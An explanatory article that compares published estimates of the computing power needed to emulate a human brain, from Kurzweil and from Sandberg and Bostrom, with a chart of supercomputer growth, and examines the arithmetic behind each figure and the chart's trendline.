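# Estimates of the computation needed to emulate a human brain, compared with the growth of supercomputers

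## The chart and how to read it

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to reproduce a particular brain's workings on a computer closely enough that the model behaves as that brain would. Nobody has done this for a human brain. It would require, among other things, a very fast computer, and there are two well-known sets of estimates of how fast. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, gave two figures in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008) gave a longer series in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The figures range from 10^15 operations per second (a one followed by fifteen zeros) to 10^43. They differ so much because a model can include more or less of the brain's biology, and each added layer of detail requires more computing power.

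A chart that has appeared in the Wikipedia articles on artificial general intelligence and mind uploading compares these estimates with the growth of supercomputers. Horizontal lines mark the estimates, dots mark the record-holding supercomputers since 1993, and a sloping trendline extends their growth to 2065. Where the trendline crosses a horizontal line, the bottom axis shows the year in which supercomputers would reach that estimate if the trend continued.

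### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The human brain contains about 86 billion nerve cells, or neurons, according to the encyclopedia article *Mind uploading*. A neuron receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own along another fibre, the axon, as brief electrical pulses called spikes or action potentials. The axon meets the next cell at a synapse, which most signals cross as chemicals called neurotransmitters. *Artificial general intelligence*, a Wikipedia article copied on Knowledge (XXG), puts the number of synapses in an adult brain at 100 to 500 trillion. To a first approximation, a neuron either fires a spike or does not, so a simple model can record only when each spike occurs and ignore its shape.

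An estimate of the brain's computing demand is essentially the number of parts multiplied by how often each part changes and by how many arithmetic steps a computer needs for each change. The estimates rise from 10^15 to 10^43 because molecules are far more numerous than synapses and change far faster.

### Who drew the chart, and what is on it

Tga.D, a user of Wikimedia, the movement behind Wikipedia, made the chart *Estimations of Human Brain Emulation Required Performance* by combining numbers from Kurzweil and from Sandberg and Bostrom with supercomputer records. Tga.D uploaded the first version in December 2012 and a revised one in February 2023. The plotting code and data accompany the image, so anyone can check how it was made.

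The vertical axis shows floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the number of additions or multiplications of decimal numbers a machine performs each second. Kurzweil used a looser unit, "calculations per second", which the chart treats as equivalent to FLOP/s. Two of the chart's ten horizontal lines are his, at 10^16 and 10^19. The other eight come from Sandberg and Bostrom, who distinguish eleven levels of detail. The chart has no lines for the two coarsest levels or the finest, quantum interactions.

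| Height (FLOP/s) | Label on the chart | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | Analog network population model | The activity of groups of neurons |
| 10^16 | Functional simulation | What each brain region does, without its parts |
| 10^18 | Spiking neural network | Single neurons, their spikes and their synapses |
| 10^19 | Neural simulation | Neurons and synapses in more biological detail |
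| 10^22 | Electrophysiology | Currents and voltages inside each neuron |
| 10^25 | Metabolome | The same, with the cell's small-molecule chemistry |
| 10^26 | Proteome | The same, with protein levels |
| 10^27 | States of protein complexes | The same, with the states of assembled proteins |
| 10^30 | Distribution of complexes | The same, with their positions in the cell |
| 10^43 | Stochastic behavior of single molecules | The random behaviour of each molecule |

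Tga.D's labels need careful reading because seven sit half a power of ten above their lines, while "Analog network population model", "Spiking neural network" and "Stochastic behavior of single molecules" sit half a power below.

The dots come from the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers published every June and November since 1993. It ranks machines by their speed on HPL, or Linpack, a benchmark in which they solve a large dense system of linear equations. Tga.D's data start with the CM-5 at 5.97 × 10^10 FLOP/s in June 1993 and end with Frontier at 1.102 × 10^18 in June 2022. The data have 32 entries, one for each list on which the top speed rose, and the plotting program joins them with straight segments. The actual top speed rose in steps. Tianhe-2A led from June 2013 at 3.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s until Sunway TaihuLight displaced it in June 2016 at 9.3 × 10^16, but the chart shows a smooth climb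 between the two.

The years on the chart come from Tga.D's trendline, which follows the fastest machine in the world, whatever its price, and not from the sources of the estimates. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, which reproduces entries from Sandberg and Bostrom's table of processing demands, gives the same 10^18 for a spiking neural network. But the years in that table are the earliest in which $1 million would buy the computer.

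### Emulating a brain and matching what it does

The word "emulation" in the chart's title does not fit every line on the chart. Sandberg and Bostrom define a simulation as mimicking a system's outward results, and an emulation as also mimicking the internal causal dynamics that produce them. In their formal definition, a system has a state x(t) that changes by a rule f under inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and it produces outputs g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state X and rule F, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

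No model of a brain is likely to meet that standard exactly. Even a circuit of three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences at the start grow until the model no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. The model would then behave in a way that the real brain might have.

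Emulation in this sense is attractive because it may not require anyone to understand how a brain produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that a complete database of the parts, together with the local rules by which the parts change one another, would be enough. But the computer has to work through every part at the chosen level. Kurzweil's lower figure, 10^16, is the second-lowest line on the chart of "emulation" requirements, but it is an estimate for functional equivalence rather than emulation. Functional equivalence means doing what a brain region does by whatever method takes the fewest operations, which requires somebody to know what the region does.

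Another target is to match the brain's performance on tasks without copying the brain. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith investigated this for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In *New report on how much computational power it takes*, he asks only that the FLOP/s be enough in principle for the tasks, whether or not the machine's internal dynamics resemble the brain's. His full report concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. That figure is level with the lowest line on the chart but doesn't support that line, because Carlsmith was not estimating the computation needed to emulate a brain.

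The caption that long accompanied the chart adds to the confusion. In *Mind uploading updated* (2018), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article on mind uploading, the caption says that Kurzweil believes uploading will be possible at "neural simulation", while the Oxford report is "less certain about where consciousness arises". But the workshop behind the Oxford report deliberately left theory of mind aside. The demand figures concern how much of the brain's machinery a computer would have to calculate, and they would be the same under almost any view of consciousness.

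### Why the trendline is straight

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiplications rather than equal additions, so the step from 10^15 to 10^16 takes up as much room as the step from 10^42 to 10^43. The chart needs this kind of axis because on an ordinary one ending at Frontier's speed, every record-holder up to the end of 2011 would lie in the bottom hundredth of the plot.

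Anything that grows by the same percentage each year appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis, because it rises by the same distance each year. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) makes this point about Gordon Moore's 1965 graph of the number of components on a chip. A line that bends upward means that the percentage is rising. The roboticist Hans Moravec's *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998) plots such a curve for the computing speed that $1,000 would buy from 1900 onward. That speed rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, doubling about every four years, and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, doubling about every two years.

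Tga.D's trendline has no bend. Its formula in the plotting code is

speed = 8.7 × 10^10 × 2^((year − 1993)/1.2)

The first number is the line's height in 1993, in FLOP/s. The 1.2 is the doubling time in years: after 1.2 years the exponent has risen by one and the speed has doubled. This amounts to growth of about 78% a year. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the straight line directly:

log10(speed) = 10.94 + 0.251 × (year − 1993)

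The trend thus rises tenfold every four years. It is fitted to all the records, so it need not pass through any one of them. It lies about 46% above the CM-5 in 1993 and about 49% above Frontier in June 2022. These gaps are hard to see because the image is 600 pixels high and covers 36 powers of ten, so a factor of two spans only about five pixels, roughly the thickness of the trendline.

Tga.D describes the image as assuming a doubling every 1.1 years, but the code and the chart's key have 1.2, with a note that this is the best fit as of the June 2022 list. The 1.1 figure is older than that fit, since it already appears in the 2018 blog copy. When Tga.D added newer machines in February 2019, the trendline stayed as it was because, according to the accompanying comment, "the divergence from expected seems more relevant". Viewers could then see supercomputers falling behind the earlier expectation.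 The 2023 version has a slower line fitted to the newer records, which removed most of the visible shortfall. The caption in Knowledge (XXG)'s copy of the artificial general intelligence article still has 1.1 years, although the article mentions events of 2024. A separate but similar chart in doc.surf's *Mind uploading* has a doubling every 14 months, or 1.17 years.

### From a line to a date

The crossing date is the year in which the trend reaches a given demand. To find it, set the trend's speed equal to the demand and solve for the year:

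demand = starting speed × 2^((crossing date − start year)/doubling time)

Divide both sides by the starting speed, then take the logarithm to base 2, which counts how many doublings separate the two speeds. Rearranged, this gives

crossing date = start year + doubling time × log2(demand / starting speed)

The spiking neural network estimate, for example, is 10^18 FLOP/s, about 11.5 million times the starting speed of 8.7 × 10^10. Twenty-three doublings multiply a speed by 8.4 million and twenty-four by 16.8 million, so reaching the estimate takes 23.45 doublings. At 1.2 years each, they take 28.1 years from 1993, which gives 2021.1. In Tga.D's data, a whole-number year stands for that year's June list, so the crossing falls in roughly August 2021. Frontier, the first machine on the list above 10^18, arrived in June 2022, less than a year behind the trend.

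No human brain was emulated when supercomputers crossed that estimate. A crossing date concerns only hardware. In his post at Coefficient Giving, Carlsmith calls forecasts of this type "classic" and raises the basic objection that somebody must also write the software, which might be very hard. He notes that Moravec and Kurzweil both recognised this problem.

The formula also shows how far an error in the estimated demand shifts the date. If the true demand is ten times the estimate, the logarithm grows by log2(10), or 3.32, whatever the original figure was, and the date moves 3.32 doubling times later. With a doubling time of 1.2 years, that is almost exactly four years. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two shifts the date by only 1.2 years, and one that is wrong by a factor of a thousand shifts it by twelve. The choice among the chart's lines can matter much more, since they span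 28 powers of ten, or about 112 years of growth at the trend's pace. The same conversion works on other records. Denning (2017) reports that the fastest computers gained twelve powers of ten between 1965 and 2015; fifty years divided by twelve, and again by 3.32, gives a doubling time of 1.25 years, which he rounds to 1.3.

An error in the starting speed also has little effect. Starting from the CM-5's measured speed instead of the fitted value would delay every date by about eight months. An error in the doubling time matters more, because it is multiplied by the number of doublings needed to reach a line, so its effect is larger for higher lines. With the same starting speed, shortening the doubling time from 1.2 to 1.1 years would move the 10^18 crossing 2.3 years earlier, to the spring of 2019. The trend would also reach 10^30 in about 2063, shortly before the chart ends. At 1.2 years,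 it reaches only 10^29 by 2065 and doesn't meet either of the top two lines within the chart.

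## How Kurzweil reached 10^16 and 10^19

Six years before *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil published a figure close to the chart's 10^16 line. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he took the brain to have 100 billion neurons (10^11), with an average of 1,000 connections each, and assumed that every connection performs 200 calculations per second:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

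This estimate counts one event at a synapse as one calculation and assumes that every connection works at the same constant rate. It does not account for what any part of the brain does.

Kurzweil changed his method in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that a computer need not replicate every neural connection, because a model of what a brain region does is often simpler than a model of its neurons. He therefore looked for parts of the brain whose work engineers had already reproduced in software. For each part, he multiplied the computing power the software needed by the size of the whole brain relative to that part. He was aiming only for the nearest power of ten.

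### Three parts of the brain, scaled up

The first part is the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Besides detecting light, it picks out edges and movement before sending signals to the rest of the brain. Kurzweil took his estimate for the retina from Moravec, who had long experience writing vision programs for robots. The retina processes about a million small patches of the image ten times a second, for a total of ten million detections per second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The tissue that does this processing weighs about 0.02 grams. A 1,500-gram brain is 75,000 times heavier, which gives 7.5 × 10^13 instructions per second for the whole brain, or roughly 10^14.

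The second estimate is based on hearing. People locate a sound partly by the tiny difference in when it reaches each ear. Lloyd Watts, who studies the auditory system, wrote software that does the same by imitating the brain regions responsible. He estimated that matching human performance would take 10^11 calculations per second. Kurzweil estimated that these regions contain at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, so he multiplied by 1,000 and again reached 10^14. Since 0.1 percent is a minimum, 10^14 is the most this method can give. If the regions held 1 percent of the neurons, the answer would be 10^13.

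For the third estimate, Kurzweil used a University of Texas simulation of part of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The simulation represented 10^4 neurons and required about 10^8 calculations per second, or 10^4 for each neuron. Multiplying that rate by the brain's 10^11 neurons gives 10^15 calculations per second.

Kurzweil's three calculations gave results from 10^14 to 10^15, but he used 10^16 in the rest of the book because the reverse engineering of the brain was still at an early stage. He called the higher figure "more conservative" because a larger requirement pushes his forecast dates later. The chart's 10^16 line therefore includes a safety margin of ten to a hundred times over his calculated results.

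Kurzweil did not always distinguish functional equivalence from emulation. He told Computerworld that 10^16 calculations per second would be enough "to emulate all the regions of the brain", which may help explain why a figure for functional equivalence appeared on a chart of emulation requirements.

### Copying a particular person

Kurzweil thought functional simulation was enough to recreate human pattern recognition, intellect and emotional intelligence. Copying a particular person's knowledge, skills and personality might require more computation, because the computer may have to simulate individual neurons and their parts. To estimate how much, he again counted connections. The brain's 10^11 neurons, with 10^3 connections each, have 10^14 connections in total. A connection takes about five milliseconds to reset after it acts, so it can act at most 200 times a second, the same rate as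 in the 1999 calculation. This gives 2 × 10^16 synaptic transactions per second, which Kurzweil rounded down to 10^16.

He then allowed about 1,000 calculations for each transaction. A neuron does not simply add up its inputs. Its dendrites and other parts respond nonlinearly, meaning that twice the input need not produce twice the effect, and a computer has to work through these responses. So:

10^16 transactions per second × 10^3 calculations per transaction = 10^19 calculations per second

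This is the chart's "Neural simulation" line. Without the rounding it would be 2 × 10^19.

The 10^16 in this multiplication is a number of synaptic transactions, whereas the 10^16 on the chart is the number of calculations needed for functional equivalence. The two match only because of a safety margin and some rounding. In 1999 Kurzweil counted one calculation per transaction, so the distinction did not arise. With the 2005 figure of 1,000 calculations per transaction, the 1999 method would have given 2 × 10^19. His lower estimate stayed near 10^16 because he had switched to a different method.

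Kurzweil presents the thousandfold gap between the two figures as something that "Hans Moravec and others have speculated". The 10^19 figure also depends on his safety margin, and is 10,000 to 100,000 times the results of his three scaled-up models. Detailed simulation can require a lot of computation. A Physics Forums thread, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, quotes a 1985 *Byte* article by John Stevens on simulating a single retinal nerve cell in full. Simulating ten milliseconds of the cell's activity would require solving about 500 simultaneous nonlinear equations 100 times, which would take a Cray supercomputer at least several minutes. Even at two minutes, the computer would be 12,000 times slower than the cell. Moravec estimates that edge and motion detection for the whole retina takes 10^9 instructions per second, because his programs do not represent the cells.

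Kurzweil regarded 10^19 as an upper bound. The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2015) objects that Kurzweil relied on the neuroscience of 2005 and left out computation inside the connections between neurons. This objection is stronger against the 1999 calculation than against the 10^19 figure, which includes a factor of 1,000 to allow for such details. But Kurzweil gives that factor as a round number, without a range, and if it is too small, 10^19 is not an upper bound.

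### Does the rest of the brain resemble the retina?

Researchers could program only the parts of the brain whose jobs they understood, so Kurzweil's sample was not random. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, says that the retina is convenient because its function is straightforward "compared with the brain's other mysteries". It also performs much the same operation at a million places in the image. Kurzweil describes the brain as hundreds of specialised regions. One that handles language or planning might need far more computing per gram than the retina, or far less. Nobody could measure this in 2005 because no program did such a region's work at a human level.

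The cerebellum is a better starting point in one respect. It contains more than half of the brain's neurons, and Kurzweil notes that it repeats a basic wiring pattern billions of times, so scaling from 10^4 of its neurons to the whole cerebellum is fairly safe. But extrapolating from the cerebellum to the cortex assumes that a cortical neuron takes about as much computation to imitate as a cerebellar one.

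The choice of scaling factor matters as well. Kurzweil scaled the retina by mass but the other two parts by number of neurons. Moravec used several ratios over the years. His 1998 chapter compares volumes and makes the brain 100,000 times as large as the retina. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls an earlier version in which he scaled by neuron count and got 10^13. The counts in the 1998 chapter, 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, would give only 10^12. Here are Kurzweil's three estimates with neuron counts applied throughout:

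| Part of the brain | Calculations per second for the part | Kurzweil's scaling factor | Kurzweil's result | Result by neuron count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, edge and motion detection | 10^9 | 75,000 (mass) | 10^14 | 10^12 |
| Regions that locate sounds | 10^11 | 1,000 (neurons) | 10^14 | 10^14 |
| 10^4 neurons of the cerebellum | 10^8 | 10^7 (neurons) | 10^15 | 10^15 |

Kurzweil argued that the estimates support one another because they are similar. On a common basis, however, they differ by a factor of 1,000 instead of ten. The retina's entry in the last column is probably too low, since the 100 million neurons include light-sensitive cells that do not detect edges. Still, the agreement is hard to treat as strong evidence when it depends this much on whether one weighs tissue or counts cells.

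Moravec also checks his estimate against the brain's memory capacity. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have usually had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, which again suggests 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. But Moravec explains that computers have this ratio because it suits tasks on a human timescale, and that audio processors and aircraft controllers have different ratios. The match mostly reflects how engineers design computers, so it adds little to the case for 10^14.

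### What the models were equivalent to

"Functional equivalence" also requires a standard of comparison. Moravec compared the retina with programs that find edges and movement in video images, but he did not compare a program's output with recordings from retinal cells. The Foresight Institute quotes him as requiring "at least 100 computer instructions" per detection, assuming efficient software, whereas Kurzweil's version has "about" instead of "at least". A commenter at Serendip Studio, a science-education website, objects that edge and motion detection is only one of the retina's many tasks. A program that also did the others would need more than 10^9 instructions per second, and the estimate for the whole brain would rise in proportion.

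The hearing model had been tested more. Kurzweil has reported that the simulation's results in listening tests were similar to those of human listeners. But in the 2005 book he calls Watts's model a work in progress. Rathi (2022), in *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, found large gaps in a 2012 account of it. The model's speech and speaker recognition were at an introductory level, and it ran several representations of sound at once without integrating them. The figure of 10^11 calculations per second covers locating a sound, a small part of hearing.

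Tests of cerebellum models have been narrow too. Rathi describes a model that Hiroshi Yamaura and colleagues built in 2020, with seven layers that follow the known anatomy. They tested it on a single reflex, in which the eyes follow a slowly moving scene. The model's Purkinje cells, which are important in controlling movement, responded as real ones do in animals. This is good evidence about the reflex, but the test did not cover most of what a cerebellum does.

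Moravec has called his extrapolation from retina to brain risky. His estimate of 10^14 instructions per second amounts to 1,000 for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He doubts that this is enough to simulate a real neuron, which can fire as many as 1,000 precisely timed pulses each second. He intended the figure for very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Better programming could reduce the computation needed for each task, while adding the missing tasks would raise the total. Kurzweil's factor of ten to a hundred may or may not cover the difference.

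### Synapses per neuron and firing rates

Kurzweil's 1,000 connections per neuron are at the low end of the usual range. The course notes *CS123, Intro to AI* give 86 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. If 10,000 is right, the 1999 result becomes 2 × 10^17 and the figure for copying a person becomes 10^20. The chart's trendline would reach each of these about four years later than the original figure. The estimates from the three scaled-up models would not change, because they don't depend on the number of synapses. The lower neuron count reduces Kurzweil's totals by only 14 percent.

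Kurzweil's rate of 200 transactions per second may instead be too high. The same notes give firing rates of 0.1 to 200 per second, so he assumed that every connection in the brain runs at the maximum. That rate is right for a program that recalculates every synapse every five milliseconds, whether or not a spike arrives. It is too high for a program that calculates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, because that program's workload depends on the average firing rate, which is lower.

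The two errors can cancel out. With 86 billion neurons, 10,000 synapses each and an average of ten spikes per second, the total is 8.6 × 10^15 transactions per second, close to Kurzweil's 10^16. But the full ranges in the course notes give totals from 8.6 × 10^12 to 1.7 × 10^17, so this agreement does little to confirm his estimate.

Energy use gives a rough check on the rate. Merkle, in *Brain limits*, calculates that sending a nerve impulse one millimetre takes about 5 × 10^-15 joules. He estimates that the brain uses about 10 watts, so all its impulses together can travel at most 2 × 10^15 millimetres per second. For 2 × 10^16 transactions per second to fit within this limit, the impulses would have to reach a synapse every tenth of a millimetre, even if the brain spent all its energy on them. Closely spaced synapses could make that possible, so the limit doesn't rule out Kurzweil's rate,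 though it does make the assumption of constant maximum activity seem generous.

Kurzweil did not think such errors mattered much. If his estimate of the computation the brain requires were too low by a factor of 1,000, he wrote, the Singularity (his term for a vast expansion of intelligence through merging with machines) would come only about eight years later. A factor of a million would delay it by about 15 years and a factor of a billion by about 21. Elsewhere in the same book, he gives these delays as about nine, 17 and 24 years. The delays are short because he expected the growth of computing to keep accelerating. At the steady pace of the chart's trendline, a factor of 1,000 would mean a delay of twelve years. The effect of a bad estimate therefore depends on whether the acceleration happens, which can be tested using his forecast for cheap computers.

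### The $1,000 forecast

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second by around 2020. *Long Live AI* (Forbes, 2005) presents this as a consequence of the semiconductor industry's projections. Personal computers then provided a little over 10^9 calculations per second, and the projection in his book did not reach 10^16 until 2025. He moved the date forward by citing special-purpose chips, which he thought could improve price-performance a thousandfold, and the unused capacity of computers on the Internet, which might add another factor of 100 to 1,000.

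Even the 2025 date required faster progress than Kurzweil was observing. In an endnote he estimated that $1,000 bought about 2,000 MIPS and that this amount was doubling roughly every 400 days. At that pace, reaching 10^16 would take 22 doublings, or about 24 years, which would have meant 2029.

Consumer graphics cards are a favourable test of the forecast, because they provide a lot of arithmetic for the money and the comparison leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer. Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3080 in September 2020 at $699. Its peak speed in single precision, which uses 32-bit numbers, is 2.98 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or 4.3 × 10^13 per $1,000, so the forecast was too high by a factor of about 235. The RTX 5080, which Nvidia launched in January 2025 at $999, reaches 5.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is still too slow by a factor of about 180. Shop prices in 2026 differ from launch prices,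 but by far less than that.

The result depends heavily on precision. In 64-bit arithmetic, which the TOP500 benchmark uses, the RTX 5080 performs about 9 × 10^11 FLOP/s, which is less than 10^16 by a factor of more than 10,000. In 4-bit arithmetic, where a number can take only sixteen values, Nvidia advertises 1.8 × 10^15 operations per second. That is still less than a fifth of 10^16, even though it counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The circuits that do this 4-bit arithmetic are close to the special-purpose hardware Kurzweil was counting on, but they raise the card's speed over single precision by a factor of 32 rather than 1,000.

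Kurzweil's later figures also put $1,000 of computing well below 10^16 calculations per second. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did when the 2005 book appeared, after adjusting for inflation. Applied to the 2,000 MIPS in his endnote, this gives about 2 × 10^13 calculations per second for $1,000. The starting value is rough, so the result is good only to within about a power of ten. An increase of 11,200 times in about 18 years also means a doubling every 16 months, slower than the 13 months he reported in 2005. By this measure, the acceleration that was supposed to make errors in the brain estimate harmless did not occur.

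Kurzweil nevertheless writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity", which he still expects around 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) lists one step towards that date that looks late, a forecast from the 2005 book that $1,000 would buy 10^17 computations per second in the early 2030s. If the amount $1,000 buys doubles every 16 months from 2 × 10^13 in 2023, it would reach 10^17 in about 2040.

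Kurzweil's forecast for 2020 was about the price of the required computing speed, and he expected supercomputers to reach that speed about a decade before personal computers. Some accounts have still treated the forecast as a success. Rathi, writing in December 2021, considers it met because the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku had passed that speed, but acknowledges that the technology was not yet accessible for everyday use.

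### The lower figure of 2024

In the 2024 book, Kurzweil lowered his estimate of the brain's computing capacity to 10^14 calculations per second. He had reached the same figure in 2005 from the retina and the hearing model, before he added the safety margin. The 1999 multiplication also gives 10^14 if each connection acts once a second on average instead of 200 times. The revision therefore fits his older evidence at least as well as 10^16 did, but it has the same weaknesses, namely the scaling by mass and the narrow tests of equivalence.

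The lower figure also changes how accurate the $1,000 forecast looks. The RTX 5080 falls short of 10^14 by less than a factor of two in single precision and easily exceeds it in 4-bit arithmetic. That figure was within reach of supercomputers when the 2005 book came out, since IBM expected its Blue Gene/L to reach 3.6 × 10^14 calculations per second at about that time. The chart predates the new book and still puts functional simulation at 10^16. The trendline would cross a line at 10^14 eight years earlier.

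## How Sandberg and Bostrom calculated a demand for each level

Kurzweil gave two figures, but Sandberg and Bostrom calculated a separate demand for each of eight levels of biological detail. Their report, subtitled *A Roadmap*, grew out of a workshop in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. The participants included specialists in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing, nanotechnology and neurobiology. Sandberg and Bostrom added the participants' suggestions to an earlier white paper and described the result as only a first draft.

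One participant, John Fiala, introduced the hierarchy of levels, which Sandberg and Bostrom adapted. It runs from level 1, the coarsest, to level 11, the finest. Finer levels take more computation but less understanding. To program level 1, someone would have to know what the functional parts of the mind do. Programming level 10 requires little more than the mechanics of molecules, which physicists understand well, but the program has to apply those mechanics to every molecule in the brain.

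### One multiplication per level

A digital simulation moves forward in time steps. The computer calculates the state of every part of the model, advances the clock slightly, and calculates everything again. The usual multiplication of parts, operations and updates therefore takes this form:

demand = number of parts × operations per part per time step × time steps per second

At levels 3 and 4, a part is a connection between neurons or groups of neurons. At level 5, it is a compartment, a piece of a neuron small enough to have nearly the same voltage throughout. At levels 6 to 9, it is the amount of one substance, or of one form of a substance, in one compartment. At level 10, it is a single molecule.

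The table below lists the inputs beside the published demands, which set the heights of the lines on the chart. The "Product" column multiplies the inputs together and does not come from the 2008 report.

| Level | Parts | Operations per part per step | Steps per second | Product | Published demand (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Analog network population model | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 | 10^15 |
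| 4. Spiking neural network | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^19 | 10^18 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 (published as "per ms") | 10^4 | 10^22, or 10^21 if per millisecond | 10^22 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10^18 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 7. Proteome | 10^19 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10^20 amounts | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
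| 9. Distribution of complexes | 10^21 amounts | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^30 |
| 10. Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 10^43 |

Levels 1, 2 and 11 have no published demand because each lacks at least one input. Level 1 would consist of perhaps 100 to 1,000 functional modules, but the original table puts a question mark beside that count. Level 2 has firmer counts, with 10^5 brain regions and 10^7 connections between them. These imply about 30 megabytes of storage, but the number of operations a region needs depends on what it computes, which nobody knows in general.

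Level 11 covers quantum interactions in and between molecules, so its operations would act on qubits, the units of quantum information. The table has no conversion from qubit operations to floating-point operations. Sandberg and Bostrom think the computing power for level 11 may be fundamentally out of reach.

### Groups of neurons and single spikes

Level 3 divides the brain's 10^11 neurons into 10^8 populations of about a thousand neurons each. The model keeps only the average activity of each population. Each of the 10^13 connections requires one operation 100 times a second, which gives 10^15 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom also class Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second as level 3.

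Level 4 represents every neuron separately, with its spikes and the changing state of its synapses. There are now 10^4 connections for each neuron, or 10^15 in total. The time steps also have to be shorter, because the exact timing of spikes can matter. When two connected neurons fire within a few milliseconds of each other, the order in which they fire can decide whether the connection grows stronger or weaker. Sandberg and Bostrom consider it "probably conservative" to assume that an emulation needs a resolution finer than 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds. Level 4 uses steps of one millisecond, towards the coarse end of that range, and allows ten operations per connection:

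10^15 connections × 10 operations × 10^3 steps per second = 10^19 FLOP/s

The published figure is 10^18. It would be correct for 10^14 connections, but the count is unlikely to be a misprint, because the storage table also uses 10^15. The figure would also be correct if each update took one operation instead of ten. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, does the first part of the same calculation. He multiplies 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 1,000 steps per second to get 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, and notes that this still has to be multiplied by the number of operations in each update. Sandberg and Bostrom may have left out that multiplication.

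The chart's "Spiking neural network" line is therefore ten times lower than its inputs imply. At 10^19, it would coincide with Kurzweil's "Neural simulation" line. The published figure of 10^18 may still be a reasonable estimate, because the brain may have fewer synapses than Sandberg and Bostrom assumed. With 100 to 500 trillion synapses, the same multiplication gives 10^18 to 5 × 10^18.

Kurzweil's 1999 figure of 2 × 10^16 is also a level 4 estimate in Sandberg and Bostrom's classification. Their figure of 10^19 is 500 times larger because they assume ten times as many connections as he did, update each one five times as often, and allow ten operations per update instead of one.

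Almost all of the demand at this level comes from the synapses, not the neurons themselves. *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004) compares eleven models of a single neuron by the number of operations each needs to simulate one millisecond. The simplest, "integrate-and-fire", adds up its inputs until they reach a threshold, then fires and resets. It takes about five operations, but it reproduces so few of the firing patterns of real neurons that Izhikevich advises against using it in simulations. His own model takes 13 operations and can reproduce all 20 of the patterns he considered. Running it for 10^11 neurons would take 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about 0.01% of the 10^19 total.

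### Updating synapses that have nothing to do

Like Kurzweil's 200 transactions per second, the level 4 calculation includes every synapse at every step, whether or not a spike arrives. In their chapter on neural simulation, Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formula for a program that updates only the neurons at every step and leaves each synapse until a spike reaches it. They take the formula from a 2007 review by Brette and colleagues:

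demand = (c_U × N / dt) + (c_P × F × N × p)

The first term is the computation needed to update the neurons. N is the number of neurons, dt is the length of a time step in seconds, and c_U is the number of operations needed to update one neuron. The second term is the computation needed to pass on spikes. F is the average number of spikes per neuron per second, p is the number of synapses per neuron, and c_P is the number of operations each spike causes at each synapse.

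Suppose a brain has 10^11 neurons with 10^4 synapses each, the neurons fire once a second on average, and each time step lasts one millisecond. If each neuron takes 13 operations per step and each spike takes ten at each synapse it reaches, the neurons require 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s and the synapses 10^16. The total is about 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP/s, roughly 900 times less than the figure of 10^19 for the same number of neurons and synapses.

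This saving is possible only if the program can skip updating a synapse between spikes. In some models it can, because the synapse's state changes in a known way and the program can calculate the current value when the next spike arrives. Skipping updates is harder where neurons influence each other continuously through direct electrical links called gap junctions. A count of arithmetic operations also leaves out the work of moving information about spikes around a large computer. Still, the demand for level 4 depends on how the program works as well as on how much biology it includes, and the published table assumes a method that needs a lot of computation.

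### Currents inside the neuron

Level 5 adds the electrical activity within each neuron, including the dendrites' nonlinear responses, which Kurzweil accounted for with his factor of 1,000. A model that treats each neuron as a single point may miss these responses.

In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published the classic equations for a neuron's electrical activity. A spike arises as ions (charged atoms) pass through channels in the cell's membrane. The equations treat the membrane as a capacitor, which stores charge, and the channels as resistances that change with the voltage. At the time, calculating a single spike took eight hours on a hand-cranked calculator.

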